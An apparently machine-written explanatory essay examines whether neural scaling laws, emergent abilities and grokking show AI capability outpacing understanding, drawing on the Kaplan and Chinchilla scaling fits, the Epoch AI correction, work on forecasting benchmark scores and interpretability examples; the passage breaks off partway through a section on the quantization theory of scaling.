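# Whether scaling laws and grokking show that AI capability can outrun the understanding of intelligence

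## The claim and its two meanings

Scaling laws and grokking are findings about neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a network's performance to its size, its training data, or the amount of computation used to train it. Grokking happens when a network starts answering new cases correctly long after it has fitted its training examples. Researchers cite both to support the wider claim that AI capability can outrun the understanding of intelligence.

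The word "understanding" makes the claim ambiguous. The claim may mean that researchers build systems they cannot explain, or that the systems perform well without understanding what they are doing. People easily confuse the two meanings, and a finding that is good evidence for one can be no evidence for the other.

### How training and testing work

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Parameters are the numbers in that arithmetic that training may change, and a large language model (a network that predicts text) has billions of them or more. Nobody picks their values. Developers start from random numbers, run the network on examples, and compute the loss, a single number for how wrong its predictions are. For a language model the loss on one word is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that really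 came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6. Training then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the average loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each parameter, and η for the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. Developers repeat the step many times, and the total amount of calculation is called compute. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites that report's estimate that the largest training runs in 2025 probably used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

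A falling training loss does not show what a network has learned. Suppose developers train a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which form 10,000 ordered pairs. They use the sums for 5,000 pairs as training data and hold back the other 5,000 as test data. The network could memorise the training data by storing 5,000 separate answers, but it would then have no method for working out the test sums. Or it could generalise by learning a procedure for addition, and get the test sums right too. The training loss would be close to zero either way, so developers need the test data to distinguish memorisation from generalisation, and the test works only if none of those sums leaked into training.

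A benchmark is a standard version of this kind of test, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, that developers use to compare models. Timothy Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, gives two conditions for treating a high score as evidence of a broader ability. The model must not have trained on the benchmark's questions, and it must have learned the concept the benchmark's makers had in mind.

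### Whose understanding

Researchers' understanding is people's ability to explain and predict an AI system's abilities. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov, was completely understood in this sense, because its engineers could have said what every number in the program meant and how changing it would affect the play. The example comes from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

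Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words over others or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He cites his colleague Chris Olah's remark that developers grow these systems more than they build them. Developers choose the architecture, the type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis, but the mechanisms inside form on their own. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard also compares a language model to a plant, saying that you can water a tomato plant and weed around it and still have no idea how it works.

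Researchers can sometimes find out why a model makes a particular mistake. For a time, language models would answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, looked at which internal signals were strongest in a small model as it gave this answer. Some of the strongest were usually associated with dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed the signals for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

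How much understanding is missing depends on the level of explanation one wants. Amodei grants that people understand many systems, such as snowflakes and economies, in principle but not in detail. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another companion page to the Yudkowsky and Soares book, makes a related point about fire, which chemistry explains even though no chemist can tell which ember will fly off a log first. On this view, a science of intelligence is possible even if nobody ever deciphers ChatGPT. Explaining how a finished model works is also different from explaining why it came to work that way. A researcher whom Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed about the training of language models said that most work on their internals addresses the first question, while her own addresses the second.

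The model's understanding is whatever a system has beyond right answers, such as a correct rule that it can apply in new cases. Nguyen illustrates its absence with the well-known finding that image classifiers recognise cows much more readily against grass than on a beach. The classifiers use grass as a clue that a cow is present, which fails when the cow is somewhere else. Researchers understand this failure fairly well, even though the classifier lacks understanding. The reverse can also happen, when a network has learned a correct rule that nobody has yet located among its parameters. Evidence that one kind of understanding is missing therefore doesn't show whether the other is missing too.

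Philosophers disagree about what a machine would need in order to understand, and some of their answers make the question impossible to settle by experiment. If successful behaviour is understanding, as a strict behaviourist holds, then capability can hardly outrun it. If understanding requires perceiving and acting in the world, then a system trained only on text lacks it, whatever its scaling curves or test results. A more modest requirement, which researchers can test, is that the system has learned a correct rule that carries over to new cases.

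### The argument, premise by premise

For researchers' understanding, the best version of the argument goes like this:

1. Gradient descent needs examples and a loss. It does not need a person who knows what the finished network computes.
2. More parameters, data and compute lower the loss by amounts that developers can forecast, and a lower loss tends to bring more abilities.
3. Money buys parameters, data and compute more dependably than it buys explanations.
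4. The forecast covers the loss. It does not cover which abilities will come with it, so some of them arrive unannounced.

If these hold, capability pulls ahead of researchers' understanding by default, and more spending widens the gap.

Capability could also outrun the model's own understanding, because training and benchmarks reward right answers regardless of the computation that produced them. A network that has learned a shortcut scores as well as one that has learned the rule, as long as the shortcut works on the questions asked. Scale does not obviously help or hurt. A bigger network might store more shortcuts, or it might learn the rule because the rule fits more of the data.

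Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, gives the history behind the premise about gradient descent. Early AI researchers wanted a working theory of cognition and did not get one. Most researchers today, he writes, have given up on understanding minds and instead train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. He is referring to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the machine learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Sutton observed that search and learning, which improve with more computation, kept beating methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, which he called "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Soares accepts that this approach is probably the fastest route to powerful systems, but he worries that it reveals so little about how they work.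 He doubts that anyone can safely direct a system smarter than people without a science of such minds.

In a comment under the essay, one reader objects that Soares treats building and understanding as unrelated, as if the details of parameters, compute and data did not matter. The objection has some merit, because choosing data and keeping a large training run stable take considerable skill. But that skill is mostly knowledge of what works, and Soares is asking for knowledge of what the resulting network does.

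Almost no one who studies the internals of these models disputes that they are poorly understood. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm later conceded the point. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier lab has a team whose job is to work out what the lab's own AI is doing.

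The premise about money is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 percent of the people and 0.01 percent of the funding that went into making AI more capable. If that is anywhere near right, nobody has yet tried spending as much on interpretability as companies spend on compute. Amodei is more hopeful. His researchers found more than 30 million distinct concepts inside one medium-sized model, though even a small model may contain a billion or more. He bet in 2025 that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years, but he also thought that immensely capable systems might come as soon as 2026 or 2027. In his version of the claim, understanding can catch up with capability but may do so too late.

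Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that AI abilities appear without warning. He pointed to few-shot learning, the ability of the language model GPT-3 to pick up a task such as translation from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. He cited grokking as evidence that a single network can also change abruptly when it is trained for longer. He added two older breaks, the turn to machine learning once storage became cheap and the rise of deep networks once compute did. The four breaks came around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. Since the gaps between them were shrinking, he argued, anyone who extrapolates trends should extrapolate this one too, and expect trends to fail more often.

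This clever argument rests on four dates that Steinhardt chose himself. He conceded that selection and recency had probably biased the list. Recent breaks are easier to remember, which would produce the same bunching. He also acknowledged that empirical findings often carry over surprisingly far. Scaling laws are a good example, since Nguyen notes that they have held across many orders of magnitude. The argument still supports the narrower point that a smooth trend in the loss is compatible with surprises in what a model can do.

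### Technique before theory

Amodei calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Others see many precedents, and the best-known dispute about them dates from December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google and his co-author Benjamin Recht had won a test-of-time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that Rahimi said on stage that machine learning had become alchemy, meaning that the field relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody could properly justify. One example was batch normalisation, a widely used way of rescaling the signals inside a network.

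Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he listed inventions that came before their theories: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before flight aerodynamics. He compared blaming engineers for the missing theory to blaming James Watt for not being Carnot. Theorists, he argued, rarely take up a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. He also argued that impatience for theory can do harm. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, because no theorem guaranteed that training would succeed.

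The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. LeCun agreed that theory had fallen behind practice. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed the field up. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) then explained that they wanted controlled experiments more than mathematics, and "more effort in justification, not less invention". Nobody in the exchange denied that capability was ahead of researchers' understanding, but they disagreed about whether this deserved criticism.

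The precedents support the conclusion that people can, and commonly do, build a thing first and explain it later, and that the explanation often comes because the thing exists. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* adds the example of ships, which people built and improved for millennia before the Navier-Stokes equations described the motion of fluids in the 19th century.

LeCun's examples do not justify confidence that a theory of AI will arrive, let alone before anyone needs it, because his list contains only inventions for which a theory did turn up. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) describes a less comfortable precedent in cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman, which it also compares to alchemy. The Vigenère cipher was thought unbreakable for about three centuries, until 19th-century codebreakers found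 a general method for breaking it. Even a successful theory may disappoint. According to Synced's account of the dispute, LeCun doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks would ever come, and compared them to the Navier-Stokes equations.

Writers also disagree about whether AI researchers' ignorance is the same kind as that of earlier engineers. In VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, Thomas Krendl Gilbert objects that earlier engineers relied on natural science they already understood, so that someone who dams a river knows what the water will do. This overstates the history, since Watt had no thermodynamics, though he did know what each valve was for. Nguyen puts the difference more carefully. Medicine also works with incomplete theory, but nobody calls it alchemy, because a doctor can usually say whether a question concerns a cell or an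 organ. With a neural network, it is often unclear whether to look for the cause of a behaviour in single neurons, the training data or the training process.

Aircraft are a mixed case. According to the comment under Soares's essay, the Wright brothers began with published aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong, and started to compile their own. They had no finished theory, but their 1901 wind tunnel tests of model wings were the kind of controlled experiment that Rahimi and Recht were asking for.

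And none of these precedents has any bearing on the model's understanding. A steam engine has no subject matter to get right or wrong.

### What would count as evidence

The test of researchers' understanding is what they can predict in advance. Soares says he would be impressed if researchers wrote by hand a small program that does part of what a trained network does and that nobody previously knew how to write, or if they identified a strange failure in advance rather than by trial and error. Regular successes of this kind on large models would undermine the first reading, while abilities that keep surprising developers support it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes new capabilities as often hard to predict "even for developers". An accurate forecast of the loss falls somewhere between.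 It is predictive knowledge, and very valuable to a company about to pay for a training run, but it contains no account of what the network will be doing when it reaches that loss.

A high score is weak evidence about a model's understanding until someone checks how the model got it. The second reading gains support when the score collapses after a change that should not matter, such as putting a beach behind a cow, or when the test questions turn up in the training data. It loses support when the model solves new problems that any known shortcut would get wrong. Stronger evidence against it comes when researchers find a rule inside the network, alter it, and see the answers change as the rule predicts.

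A single silly mistake is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Once the Transluce researchers had suppressed the dates and the Bible verses, the same small model compared 9.9 and 9.11 correctly, so it presumably already had some way of comparing decimals. Grokking shows that correct answers can also mislead. For a long stretch, the network answers every training question correctly but shows no sign of a rule on new ones. When the rule later appears, the training score does not change because it was already perfect.

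## Fitted curves: what scale predicts and what it does not

Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they first train many small models and extrapolate from them using formulas called scaling laws. These formulas have predicted loss well enough that companies use them to decide how to spend their computing budgets. Their predictions of particular abilities have been less consistent, though they have improved since late 2025.

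### Two laws that disagreed

The law that made the subject famous comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. They trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. A token is the unit of text that a language model predicts, usually a word or part of one.

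The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not in short supply:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c come from the fit and have no deeper meaning, because they depend on how the text is split into tokens. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model is small or large. The exponent for compute is so small that halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The network's shape mattered little by comparison, since altering the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent.

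Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra compute should go mostly into bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should use more than five times the parameters but less than twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exponent is larger for data than for parameters, which would suggest that adding data lowers the loss faster. Kaplan and colleagues still favored bigger models because they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

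The 2020 laws also contradict one another if extended far enough. The recommended recipe adds so little data as compute grows that the loss predicted by the compute law eventually falls below the lowest loss the data law predicts for that much data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at roughly a trillion parameters and 9 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, give or take a factor of ten, and that their laws must fail there or earlier. They thought that point was many orders of magnitude away, but in 2021 Gopher's training came within a factor of two of their compute estimate.

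Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then redid the work with larger models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best use of a compute budget in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave valley-shaped loss curves with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses. All three methods gave roughly the same result, that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

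To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of its parameters and over four times its data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. A panel of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. So the curve correctly predicted which design would be better, but the forecasters underestimated the score.

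The first study had given different advice partly because, as Hoffmann and colleagues noticed, it used one schedule for every model. Developers gradually shrink the step size η during training, on a schedule that should match the length of the run. A loss read off partway through a long run was therefore higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached, which distorted the trade-off between size and data. Many of the earlier models were also very small, and the best-fitting line bends slightly as models grow. For about two years, developers followed a smooth and closely fitted trend and built models that were too big for their compute budgets.

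### What the terms of the formula mean

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has three parts:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. Even someone who knew everything about English could not be sure which word follows "she opened the", and E measures that remaining uncertainty, averaged over all text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, since even the best network of that size predicts less well than a perfect predictor. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, with a limited number of steps. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

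Compute comes in through a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. Ten times the compute, split evenly, therefore means √10 or about 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as many tokens. Starting from a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula gives:

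| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^a | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| B/D^b | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.86 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.07. Whether this small drop matters depends on which tokens improve, which the average loss does not show. The model may now give every correct token 7 or 8% more probability than before. But the same drop would result if 99 tokens in 100 stayed as they were and the probability of the hundredth rose from 1 in 2,000 to 70%. In that case the model might have learned something specific, such as how to finish a sum.

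The constants in the table are also wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to reproduce the fit two years later in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The group did not have the original data, so it recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. The formula with its published constants fitted those dots badly. The published error bars were also far too narrow, since such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

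DeepMind's researchers confirmed the main cause. Their fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points when it should have added them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 did further damage. The refitted formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and with it the loss in the worked example falls from 1.97 to 1.92.

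The correction did not change the practical advice. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which matches what Chinchilla used. The estimate of E, however, rose by more than 0.12, which is more than the gain from ten times the compute under either set of constants. The original value of 1.69 was an artefact of a program that stopped early, so it did not measure how unpredictable human language is.

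*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ from one regime to another. Recent experiments support this. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. Whether they saw a law depended on how carefully they had tuned the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the step size. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. When they extended several independently fitted curves well beyond the data, the curves spread apart, mostly because each had a different estimate of E.

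A scaling law describes the best networks that skilled people can train with a given recipe, not what happens whenever someone makes a network bigger. Its forecasts are good for perhaps one or two further steps of scale, which is often all a company needs.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

People who buy language models care more about what the models can do than about their loss. Kaplan and colleagues already warned that a smooth fall in the loss might hide qualitative changes in these abilities, much as an economy's steady growth doesn't reveal which technologies are behind it.

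Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, adapting a definition from Steinhardt. They collected dozens of apparent examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion clearly did.

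The most instructive case is a benchmark called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example in its prompt. Its developers plausibly suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a network that reads text in both directions. But greater scale turned out to be enough. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general kind as GPT-3, and it scored above chance without any such redesign.

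Techniques can be emergent too. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, only started to beat ordinary prompting at about 100 billion parameters, so a researcher who had tried it only on small models would reasonably have given it up.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a model's underlying chance of being right may rise smoothly with scale but look like a sudden jump when the score gives no credit for partly correct answers.

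Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the scorer accepts it only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. Now let p rise in equal steps:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The first step adds about one percentage point to the score and the last adds 49. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think that an ability had appeared suddenly, although the model had improved at the same pace throughout. When Schaeffer and his co-authors replotted results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth.

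Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their emergent tasks, they found that the loss improved even in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks such as MMLU, which don't require a long answer. They also couldn't use the falling loss to predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply.

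Their first reason is weaker than it looks. Choosing an option also involves a threshold, because the model gets no credit until it gives the right option more probability than every wrong one, so a gradual shift in probabilities could still produce a fairly abrupt rise in the score. Their second reason is stronger. The table converts a forecast of p into a forecast of the score, but the forecast of p still has to come from somewhere else, and the argument doesn't explain why p should go from 0.80 to 0.95 at one scale and not another.

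All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong token often does not run. For someone who wants to use the model, the jump from 11% to 60% is real. Schaeffer and his co-authors also allowed that some genuine discontinuities could exist.

The objection does suggest that some of the surprise was avoidable. If most jumps reflect smooth underlying improvement, a researcher who tracks the right quantity can predict them, and earlier predictions failed partly because no one was measuring it. That weakens the case that large models are unpredictable by nature. But researchers can predict jumps this way only on tasks they have thought to track.

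### Forecasts of task scores

Performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. On others it gets worse and then better, or shows no trend. To find out how common these patterns are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks in a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that performance tracks a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the tasks by hand into six types of curve. Only 18 (39%) followed the simple law closely. The other 28 were inverse, non-monotonic, noisy, trendless, or flat until a sudden improvement.

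Small changes in procedure could also reverse a conclusion. Comparing models trained on different text requires measuring their loss on a common sample of text. Switching that sample from web text to computer code changed which training set looked better for a question-answering task. On a benchmark of commonsense questions, one research group found a clean trend and another found a non-monotonic one, though the groups had used some of the same training data.

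The 39% figure describes one set of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues say that better measurement methods might overcome the difficulties. Over the following year, several groups found methods that did better.

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, stopped using the loss as a stepping stone. Earlier forecasters had predicted the loss from compute and then the score from the loss, so that errors in the first step grew in the second. The Apple team fitted the score Q directly to compute:

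−ln Q = A/C^α

When compute is small, the right-hand side is large and Q is close to zero. As compute grows, Q approaches 1 along an S-shaped curve. For multiple-choice tasks, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was about two percentage points, ranging from half a point on science questions to almost six on school mathematics problems. The average relative error was about 2%, compared with more than 6% for the two-step methods.

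This result is consistent with the 39% figure. The Apple team used one training recipe, a fixed ratio of data to parameters and twelve popular benchmarks. They also left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because those scores were too noisy to fit. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation therefore becomes reliable only above a threshold of compute that differs from task to task. Their law can forecast how quickly a model will improve at something it has begun to do, but not when it will begin, which was the question in the dispute about emergent abilities.

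The Apple results also depend on the training data. When the team trained models on ordinary web pages, the curves for general questions kept their shape, but scores for code and mathematics fell to chance.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces formulas with a small neural network, NeuNeu, trained to forecast how language models' scores change during training. NeuNeu predicts the scores for the rest of a training run from the scores in the first fifth and the probabilities that the language model gives to about 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped law, even though the researchers gave that law the true future loss.

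A version of NeuNeu that received only the average probability of the tokens did worse. This fits the earlier example of the 0.07 drop, because two models can reach the same average loss through improvements in different places, and the average doesn't show where they occurred. The method is limited by needing the beginning of a run, so a company would have to start training before it could get a forecast.

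In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how good a finished model a company can expect to get from a given amount of compute. They gathered scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, most of which had been trained further after learning to predict text. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which they call a capability boundary, to the top of the distribution, so that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall below it. At 10^24 operations, the boundary is a score of 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

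The boundaries were fitted to older models, then checked on newer ones to see whether the fit held. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where newer models kept scoring above the old boundary. In a related fit, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose over the period from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than the mathematics problems do.

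Those 13-billion-parameter models improved without getting bigger. People found better data, trained small models for longer and improved the later stages of training, and some may have trained on material that resembled the test. A forecaster in 2022 who knew only the size of the model would have been wrong about its mathematics score by around 90 points. Forecasts from scale hold while data and training methods stay the same, and these have changed most in mathematics, one of the subjects where progress has been fastest.

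Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture, hyperparameters or how they split text into tokens. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on this result in their experiments and checked it on a few tasks easy enough for small models. When they plotted accuracy against loss, models with two different architectures fell on a single line.

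The correspondence between loss and abilities is useful for comparing two designs, since the one that needs less compute to reach a given loss will also need less compute to reach the corresponding abilities. This holds only while the data stay the same. Even then, a developer can reliably predict that the next model will have whatever abilities go with a loss of 1.86 without knowing what those abilities are.

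### Compute spent after pretraining

The scaling laws for loss concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now also use compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, and for letting a model make several attempts or reason at length when it answers. Do these newer uses of compute follow similar laws?

For repeated attempts they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues let models write up to k programs for each problem in two coding benchmarks, and counted a problem as solved if at least one program passed the tests. For a fixed amount of training compute, −ln Q fell roughly as a power of k, just as it falls as a power of compute when k is 1. The benefit of extra attempts was greater for models with more training compute, so they added a term for the interaction:

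ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ (ln C)(ln k)

They fitted this to the first of the two benchmarks, using smaller models and at most 32 attempts. Its predictions for larger models and more attempts were off by an average of just under three points. The resemblance is encouraging, but code is a convenient case because a user can run tests to find the one good attempt among a hundred, and there is no such test for a hundred answers to a legal question. Sampling many short answers also uses compute differently from letting a model reason for longer before answering.

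The pretraining laws in this section don't predict the effects of reinforcement learning, because none of their formulas has a term for it. Krajewski and colleagues fitted models that had only been pretrained, and warn that later training may need formulas of a different form. The models that Zhang and colleagues collected had often been through later training, in some cases including reinforcement learning, but the horizontal axis of their curves shows only pretraining compute. If reinforcement learning accounts for some of the shift in mathematics, it would appear in their results as a boundary that moves over time, which is what they found. It would be unwise to apply an exponent from pretraining to a reinforcement learning budget.

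### Forecasting without explaining

People who cite scaling laws as evidence that capability has outrun researchers' understanding usually argue that because developers can make models better by following a curve, and nobody can say why the curve holds, developers are building what they do not understand. The premises are fair. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and Krajewski and colleagues do not explain the mechanism behind their formula. There are now several theories of why power laws appear, but none of the forecasters discussed here needed one.

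The conclusion needs qualifying, because prediction is part of understanding. Researchers can predict a model's loss before anyone has built it, so for this one quantity understanding comes before capability. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. A physicist who knows the gas law but has no theory of molecules still has a partial understanding of gases. Kaplan and colleagues hoped that someone would find the underlying theory that their own laws lacked.

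NeuNeu shows that forecasts can improve without a matching gain in understanding. It forecasts task scores better than the formulas it was compared with, but it is itself a neural network with about 20 million parameters, and nobody has explained how it works. A researcher who replaces a simple formula with NeuNeu gets better predictions but loses an equation that could be inspected, criticised and corrected, as Epoch AI did with DeepMind's.

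Researchers can now forecast many benchmark scores to within a few points, provided that smaller models already score above chance and the training recipe stays much the same. The original argument's claim that forecasts cover the loss but not the abilities that come with it was fair in 2022 but is now too strong. The remaining surprises come from tasks that smaller models cannot do at all, changes in the recipe, and abilities for which nobody has written a test. Better curve-fitting may well reduce the first kind of surprise, but it can do little about untested abilities because there is no score to predict.

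Scaling curves provide little evidence about what a model understands, since a shortcut can lower the loss just as a correct rule can. A model that gets 95% of the digits right in ten-digit sums might have a rule that fails on long carries, a large store of partly memorized sums, or a mixture of the two that varies from one problem to the next. A person who adds by the usual method gets nearly all the digits right and makes mistakes that follow a pattern, such as forgetting to carry. To find out how the model adds, a researcher would have to look at which digits it gets wrong, but the scaling curve shows only the percentage it gets right.

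## Theories of why scaling laws hold

Theories of why the loss follows a power law fall into two camps. The older camp traces the power law in the loss to power laws in the data, such as the one for word frequencies. The newer camp traces it to the networks themselves and expects to see it with almost any data. The camps disagree about what would change the exponent, so experiments can test them, but each has results that the other cannot easily explain.

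### Skills learned in order of frequency

Zipf's law is an old observation about words. The commonest word in a long text occurs roughly twice as often as the second commonest and ten times as often as the tenth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, supposed that skills follow a similar pattern. They assumed that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a network has either learned or not, and that networks learn the most often used ones first. They also assumed that the kth skill on the list is useful for a share of tokens

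p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount on every token that needs it. A network that has learned the first n skills still does badly on tokens that need a rarer one, so the loss it has left to remove is proportional to

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + … ≈ constant × n^−α

Adding up the tail of a power law gives another power law, with an exponent smaller by one. If every skill needs the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, and the removable loss falls as N^−α. With limited data, a network can learn a skill only if it appears some minimum number of times. The nth skill appears about D × p_n times in D tokens, so n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

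With α = 0.4, for example, the tenth skill is 25 times rarer than the first, and the hundredth is about 630 times rarer. A network with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many skills, which removes 60% of the remaining loss. With ten times the data, a network learns about five times as many, which removes 48%.

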